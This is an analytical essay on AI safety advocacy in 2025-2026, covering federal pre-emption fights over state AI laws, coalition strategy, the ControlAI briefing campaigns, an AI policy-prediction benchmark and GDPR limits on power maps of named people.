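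In November 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were again circulating pre-emption language. That attempt also failed, and in December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were still passing more AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal pre-emption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

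### The Trahan–Obernolte draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the moratorium, it offered safety advocates something in return for pre-emption. The draft, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would require developers with revenue over $500 million to publish safety frameworks covering "catastrophic risk", meaning death or injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use and deploy them.

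The draft's revenue threshold and harm figures match SB 53's, so a state law that had been heavily cut to get it signed had become a starting point for Congress. The draft also restored some of what California had dropped, including audits twice a year. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois while still letting state attorneys general enforce the standards.

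Safety groups rejected the exchange. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would make federal law a ceiling on state laws instead of a floor. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. House Democrats opposed the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

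ARI had started advertising in Massachusetts against pre-emption before the draft came out. In July, Leicht wrote in *The Flood* that the advertisements ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked pre-emption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One advertisement ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht, who liked the draft, doubts that it would have passed in any case. He worries about the next legislator who cares about frontier safety and is willing to trade something for it, and who has now seen what happened to Trahan.

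Trahan herself did not retreat, and on 23 July she co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill that Obernolte introduced. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the June draft, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. Its sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The argument over state laws is therefore likely to continue.

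The new bill partly supports each side. ARI's allies can say that the safety provisions survived the defeat of the larger package. Leicht can reply that a bill with five original co-sponsors is still far from becoming law, and that nobody knows how many others declined to co-sponsor it because of the advertisements.

### Election money

Both camps also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a network of political action committees (PACs) that opposed candidates who wanted stricter AI laws. Public First, a network connected to ARI, supported such candidates.

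They met in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had written the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to SB 53. Leicht puts the spending in support of Bores at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had been the favourite from the start.

Leading the Future could claim to have beaten the safety movement's best-known candidate, but Lasher was ahead before the money arrived, and the fight made Bores famous and drew national attention to the industry's spending. Leicht thinks nobody has convincingly explained what the money did. He reports that the fight also did wider damage, as congressional leaders have been encouraging members to avoid taking a stand on AI for fear of becoming targets too. Safety operatives answer that staying out would have let Leading the Future build a reputation for ending careers. That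 worry is reasonable, because such a reputation would influence legislators even in districts where the PAC spent nothing.

Democrats did well across the country in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) therefore expects tougher oversight and possibly a federal standard, but no end to the patchwork of state laws. A national swing like that makes it hard to attribute the result in any one district to AI money.

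The president remains the main veto player after the swing. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that any regulation the new Congress wants must get past a president who prefers a light touch. Londono welcomes this because it favours modest bills. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. A federal AI law in 2027 will therefore need Republican support, and pre-emption is the concession that Republicans and the industry have requested most often.

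### The dispute over allies

The argument about allies goes back to the SB 1047 veto. The podcast host Rob Wiblin asked at the time whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" for one large bill that also covered disinformation and the concerns of unions and actors. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, quoted the question in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* and urged the safety movement not to join. He conceded that such an alliance might work, but he thought the movement was at heart in favour of science and technology and would lose this character among people who simply disliked AI. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller questions, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency, and looking for agreement on each.

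SB 53 was consistent with much of Ball's advice about the bill's content, but not with his advice about allies. It was narrow and dealt mostly with transparency, yet the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU and several children's groups all supported it without getting an omnibus bill in return. So a broad coalition can produce a narrow bill, at least where its members' other interests are not at stake.

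The alliance's members only had to agree on what they opposed to defeat the moratorium, but accepting the Trahan–Obernolte draft in June 2026 would have required them to agree on what they wanted in return for giving up state authority. A group that works on catastrophic risk might trade three years of that authority for federal audits. A child-safety group would gain almost nothing from the audits, and would have to trust courts to read "development" narrowly enough to spare the state laws it relies on. Each member can in effect veto a deal, because accepting one over its objections would break the alliance. Leicht says that most of the members would never accept pre-emption in exchange for narrow safety rules.

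Leicht had already warned about such ties. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), he argued that supporters like the actors' union made it easy to portray SB 1047 as an attempt to slow AI down. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he advised against "quick wins" through state bills and against joining environmentalists to fight data centres. SB 53 counts against the advice on state bills, because it shaped the federal draft that Leicht later praised.

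Leicht's remedy in 2026 is several independent safety organisations with separate funders and different politics. One might talk to Republicans about national security while another works with left-wing populists who distrust the companies. If one group rejected a deal, a legislator could try another. Opponents would also find it harder to campaign against "AI safety" if no single organisation clearly represented it. He expects a lot of new money from employees of AI companies that are about to go public, and fears that it will go to the few existing organisations unless new ones are founded.

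The first argument for consolidation is about votes. Democrats are the most likely source of technology regulation, and few of them will cross unions, child-safety groups and public opinion at once. Safety advocates have no comparable base. Leicht himself observed in 2025 that voters tell pollsters they support AI safety but seldom rank it among their priorities. A single well-funded organisation can also make a credible threat, while a legislator who faces five can pick the one that asks for least and advertise its endorsement. Leicht takes the case for consolidation seriously but thinks it overrates what extra money can achieve in a contested race. He does not really address legislators' ability to choose the least demanding group, which seems to me the strongest reason to doubt his plan.

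For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly selected issues in Washington for up to four years and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. About 60% of the campaigns for change failed. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, and defenders of existing policy had the biggest advantage. On these figures, the defeats of the moratorium and the June draft are weak evidence for the alliance's strategy, because the alliance was defending the status quo both times. It will have to overcome the same advantage to pass a federal law of its own.

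Geoffrey Lorenz's *Prioritized Interests* (2020) found that congressional committees were more likely to take up a bill when the groups lobbying for it represented many different interests, while the number of supporters and their campaign donations made little difference. Wiebke Marie Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) studied coalitions on 50 issues in five European countries and found that coalition diversity helped mainly on issues that were highly salient to the public. AI had become such an issue by 2026, so both results support keeping unions and parents as allies.

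Neither result answers Leicht's objection, however. Lorenz and Junk studied coalitions that had already agreed on a position, so the data exclude deals that an alliance's members would never have accepted. The findings are also compatible with his remedy, since independent groups can still back the same bill. If the bill needs 60 Senate votes and a Republican president's signature, it would help if Republicans already listened to some of those groups.

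## How AI policy advocates map power in 2026

Advocates need to know stakeholders' positions to choose allies and targets. Several projects now publish this information for AI policy in the United States, but they cover the whole field, and an advocate trying to pass a bill needs a map specific to that bill.

### Maps of the whole field

Mapping AI is an online directory of people, organisations and influential texts in US AI policy. Its *About this project* page lists its five-person working group by first name, including an economist, a housing-policy expert and a political strategist who has worked in the White House. The group takes existential risk seriously, but its central question is who captures the value AI creates. It wants the map to support a coordinated policy agenda ahead of the 2028 presidential election. The project's *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* lists twelve categories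 to cover, from frontier labs, chip firms and investors to unions, journalists and congressional offices. In April 2026 the site was still a "pre-launch beta", and its makers were fixing problems in the data.

An entry for a person records their regulatory stance, how openly they have stated it, when they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much risk they see and what type of influence they have. The sample entry for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists his stance as "moderate" (mandatory safety evaluations and transparency) and explicitly stated. It says he expects AGI within two to three years and classifies him as a "decision-maker", "builder" and "narrator".

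Anyone can submit an entry. The team reviews each one by hand and uses AI-assisted research to check and expand it. The scores for stance, timeline and risk are weighted averages that count people's submissions about themselves more heavily than outsiders' reports. This makes sense for timelines, since people know best what they expect, but it is riskier for regulatory stance, which they have more reason to misreport.

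A power map needs, above all, a specific decision to focus on, and the directory doesn't have one. Amodei decides what Anthropic does, but he has no vote on any bill. A person's general stance also doesn't determine their position on a particular proposal. Anthropic declined to endorse SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53 a year later, though "moderate" would have described the company both times. A campaign could use Mapping AI to make its first long list of stakeholders, but it would still have to identify the veto players and work out whom they listen to.

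Other field-wide maps have the same limit. Bloomberg Government's *Mapping the Main Power Players in AI Policy* (2026) introduces an interactive map of the companies, lobbyists and money behind efforts to shape AI rules in Washington. The Future of Life Institute's *US Federal Agencies* guide covers what each part of the executive branch may regulate and what it spends on AI. The Revolving Door Project keeps an "AI Villains Tracker" of the people behind the Trump administration's AI policy, which helps advocates find opponents but not people to persuade.

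### What courses teach

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, devotes the second unit of its Frontier AI Governance course to power. In *Power, Windows, and Dependencies*, students ask which institutions exist, how much power each has, how they depend on one another and when there will be openings to build what is missing. They start with an article by Arnold and Llerena about a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena asked whether any law required anyone to report the incident and concluded that the answer was "unclear".

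The unit includes a mapping exercise, BlueDot Impact's *Map it out*. The unit distinguishes the legal authority to act from the people, access and technical capacity needed to use it. BlueDot expects most institutions on a student's map to have the authority or the means, but not both. The readings take almost three hours. They include Leicht's account of the openings for federal legislation through 2027 and a paper on what Britain's AI Security Institute could do abroad without a new law.

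A power map should have a separate column for capacity, because the office that must enforce a law may have nobody able to assess a developer's safety framework. A campaign that stops mapping at the governor's signature leaves that office out. The unit's maps show institutions, so a student who wanted to pass a bill would still need to find the people who work in them.

Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group, trains people with no advocacy experience to brief legislators. It teaches the Direct Institutional Plan of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. The plan is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process and ask each to take a public stance. Advocates don't have to decide whom to leave out, so they need a contact list more than a power map. The New York University course described earlier involves more mapping, although it is not about AI.

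### The 100–1,000 most influential policymakers

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues that useful safety measures already exist and that governments do not impose them because policymakers don't believe in the danger. Segerie's CV (2026) lists him as executive director of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, and as an OECD expert on AI. He would target the 100 or so people worldwide who set direction and about 1,000 people around them, such as advisers, staffers and leading journalists. He would not aim only at President Trump, because he considers Trump inaccessible and thinks a president's views are roughly the average of his advisers' views.

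Segerie sorts policymakers into four levels. Those at Level 0 know that serious people see a big problem, and those at Level 1 are convinced of the existential risk. Those at Level 2 push for safety, and those at Level 3 keep pushing when it means losing something or becoming isolated. Many people he meets are below Level 0. Some of his main figures are easier for others to check than the rest.

| Claim | Figure | Basis |
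|---|---|---|
| Top 100–1,000 policymakers who have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk | A majority | Segerie's estimate |
| Policymakers he has met in international forums who are below Level 0 | At least a third | Segerie's estimate |
| Members of Congress at Level 3 | About 3 | Segerie's count |
| Members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control | 40, doubling about every 5.5 months | AIPN's tracker |
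| Senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023 | 84 with industry, 12 with civil society, 1 with academics | Corporate Europe Observatory |
| Researchers per advocate in US AI governance | 3.6 (202.5 full-time posts against 55.75) | Estimate by Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy |
| Responses to a UN consultation that explicitly mention existential risk | Under 1% of 1,534 | CeSIA's analysis |

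A reader who used a language model to check every response challenged the last figure, finding that 108 responses, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie replied that only about nine of the responses he reread described an existential threat. The 7% figure is more useful to an advocate looking for allies.

The number of members of Congress who have discussed AGI will soon be less useful. If it kept doubling every 5.5 months, all 535 members would have discussed AGI within about 21 months, and an advocate could then learn almost nothing about a member from the fact that they had mentioned it.

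The levels measure belief and effort, so they cannot replace a column for position. Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but prefers light regulation because he fears that early rules would lock in mistakes. "Below Level 0" also groups people who have never heard the argument with people who have heard and dismissed it. Ball reported after the Delhi AI summit that many in global policy circles regard "AGI" as an American construct and think that talking about it is slightly discrediting. More briefings by Americans would probably not persuade them.

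One commenter proposed eight levels instead, separating private from public concern, and Segerie agreed. The longer scale would help a campaign more, because a legislator who is privately worried needs political cover rather than another explanation of the risk.

Another commenter, a professional policy advocate, agreed with Segerie overall but was less hopeful about changing policymakers' beliefs. The commenter argued that American policymakers seek money and votes, so persuading them will be very hard if neither donors nor the public agree. Segerie told a different reader, who had stressed public pressure, that most Americans have favoured AI regulation for some time without much effect on the White House. His organisation helped bring about a French video on superintelligence that received five million views, but he said the organisation's concrete policy wins came from face-to-face conversations.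 He also pointed to individual legislators who cared a lot, such as Wiener.

The defeat of the moratorium gives some support to both sides. One senator probably decided the outcome, but that senator had reason to listen to musicians and parents.

Segerie tells readers to discount his argument because he runs a think tank that does this kind of work. He wants at least as many advocates as researchers, which would bring money to groups like his. His estimates from private meetings deserve the largest discount because nobody else can check them.

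### Do briefings change positions?

ControlAI's record in Britain looks impressive. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza) reports that about three staff began with no parliamentary contacts in December 2024. By 5 May 2026, they had 125 signatures on a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. About 48.5% of politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) likewise gives a success rate of about one in two.

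The campaign gained about 94 signatories a year, or 31 per staff member. lgonza compares this with eight other British campaigns. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 MPs in about a year, and Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask used far more staff per signature but led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft of the comparison.

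A power map makes the British result look weaker. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that just over a third of the first 70 or so parliamentarians she briefed for ControlAI were MPs. Almost a third sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, which do not vote on bills at Westminster. Ministers, who control most of what becomes law, held at least 530 documented meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

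The signatures led to a more concrete step in March 2026, when Alex Sobel MP, a ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not yet considered it when lgonza wrote.

Results elsewhere are at an earlier stage. One ControlAI employee met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in nine months, and more than 30 MPs and senators back the campaign there, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. In the United States, ControlAI reports giving over 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. None of these figures has a control group, and politicians who agree to meet a stranger about extinction are probably easier to convince than those who don't.

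Randomised experiments are less encouraging. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures. In one, a veterans' advocate briefed randomly chosen legislators in person about pending bills. Those legislators co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills he covered, compared with 16.3% in the control group. In the other three, lobbyists sent legislators research on higher-education funding and asked them to tweet their support, but this did not increase support either. One lobbyist repeated the exercise the following year with mostly the same legislators, and it still did not work.

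The problem seems to have been who gave the briefing. When a staffer for the legislature's veterans' caucus gave the same briefing as the advocate, co-sponsorship rose to 26.7%, though the gain was only about four percentage points after Camp and colleagues adjusted for differences between the bills. They also cite an earlier experiment by Yan that found no effect from an interest group's calls but some evidence of an effect from constituents' calls.

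The failure of a single briefing is consistent with the view of Segerie, who expects almost nothing from one meeting and wants several independent people to repeat the message. The experiments did not test such repetition, since each lobbyist worked alone. They also concerned ordinary bills, while many legislators ControlAI meets are hearing about superintelligence for the first time. Still, the staffer's success suggests that a campaign should find out whom a legislator trusts before it asks for a second meeting.

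### Maps drafted by AI

Language models can read far more documents than a campaign's staff can, so advocates may want them to draft a power map. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models make predictions about AI policies. It collected 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents, and human annotators coded 679 cases. Models could learn from cases before 2024 and were scored on three predictions about later ones: whether a measure would be adopted, which of 34 kinds of stakeholder it would affect, and whether it would help or harm each of them.

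Le and colleagues scored predictions of adoption by balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on measures that passed and accuracy on measures that failed. Guessing scores 0.5. A model that read only the bill scored 0.80, while a simple rule based on jurisdiction scored 0.86. Jurisdiction matters a great deal, since only 14 of the 558 AI-related bills in Congress that the researchers checked became law. Adding the events that led up to a bill raised the model's score to 0.89. A simulation with several AI agents scored 0.96, but information about the outcomes had leaked into it.

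Models were worse at choosing the stakeholders. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed stakeholders and false alarms. A single model considering all the stakeholders together scored 0.39, and separate agents, each playing one stakeholder, scored 0.28 because they claimed too often that a bill affected them. A small model trained on the benchmark's records reached 0.62. A model without that training scored 0.77 at predicting whether a bill would help or harm stakeholders when it was told which ones to consider.

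The main untrained model was a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021. Le and colleagues chose it to keep the outcomes out of its training data, but the scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 would do. To test newer models more fairly, the researchers have saved 68 predictions about pending measures to check after the current Congress ends in January 2027.

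The simulated coalitions are a reason for caution. Agents made 74 proposals for joint action, and 14 matched to form seven coalitions. One paired Anthropic with the governor of California on SB 53, which fits what happened. Another paired Anthropic with OpenAI on SB 1047, but the real companies took different sides. Le and colleagues warn that a matched pair shows a shared interest, not an agreement.

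The agents also failed to persuade one another. In a simulation of the 2022 US controls on chip exports to China, none of the 270 appeals sent by ten agents changed another agent's stance. A larger group of agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which linked the US and Chinese sides. After the researchers told agents to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions did. An advocate could therefore make the same model's map look hopeful or hopeless by changing the instructions.

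AI-drafted maps are more reliable when they are closely based on documents. *Stakeholder Suite* (Chenene, Rouhier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that maps local disputes over energy projects and links each argument to its source. The system identified stakeholders' arguments against a project (F1 of 0.94) much better than arguments in favour (0.63), so a campaign that relied on it could overlook allies. In GPS-Bench, too, records of a stakeholder's past actions improved predictions more consistently than detailed descriptions of its interests.

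A model is therefore best suited to drafting the long list and collecting dated evidence for each entry. People should still judge positions and ties. GPS-Bench's main scores cover interests rather than positions, and its public records contain little about private negotiations, where someone like Newsom may decide his position.

### Files on named people

A power map contains personal data, which brings legal duties in Europe. In July 2021, France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined the agrochemical company Monsanto €400,000 over a list of more than 200 politicians, journalists, activists and others involved in the debate about its weedkiller glyphosate. Bloomberg's *Monsanto Fined For Illegally Keeping Tabs on Politicians, Media* reported that the company had ranked them by credibility and influence without telling them. According to a news story archived by News Sniffer, each person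 had a score from one to five for influence, credibility and support for Monsanto. The influence and support scores correspond to the two axes of the organisers' grid.

CNIL did not object to the list itself. It said a company may keep such contacts if they could "reasonably expect" to be on a list because of their work or public standing, according to International Business Times' *France fines Monsanto illegally running watch lists*. Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), records breaches of two articles. Article 14 requires an organisation to inform people whose personal data it obtains from other sources, and Article 28 requires a proper contract with anyone who processes the data on its behalf.

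Adam points out in *CNIL fines Monsanto Company, July 26th 2021* that using only public sources does not remove these duties. Mapping AI uses only public information and lets people ask for changes or removal, but under Article 14 of the GDPR an organisation cannot simply wait for people to ask. A campaign covered by the GDPR should also check its contract with an AI company before uploading a map to that company's service, since the company may be processing the data on the campaign's behalf.

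Telling people they are on a map is awkward when the entry describes a minister's weak points or an ally's unreliability. Monsanto's list became public through the press, and a campaign's map could too. Campaigns are safer recording what a person has said and done, with sources, and leaving out anything they could not defend to that person.
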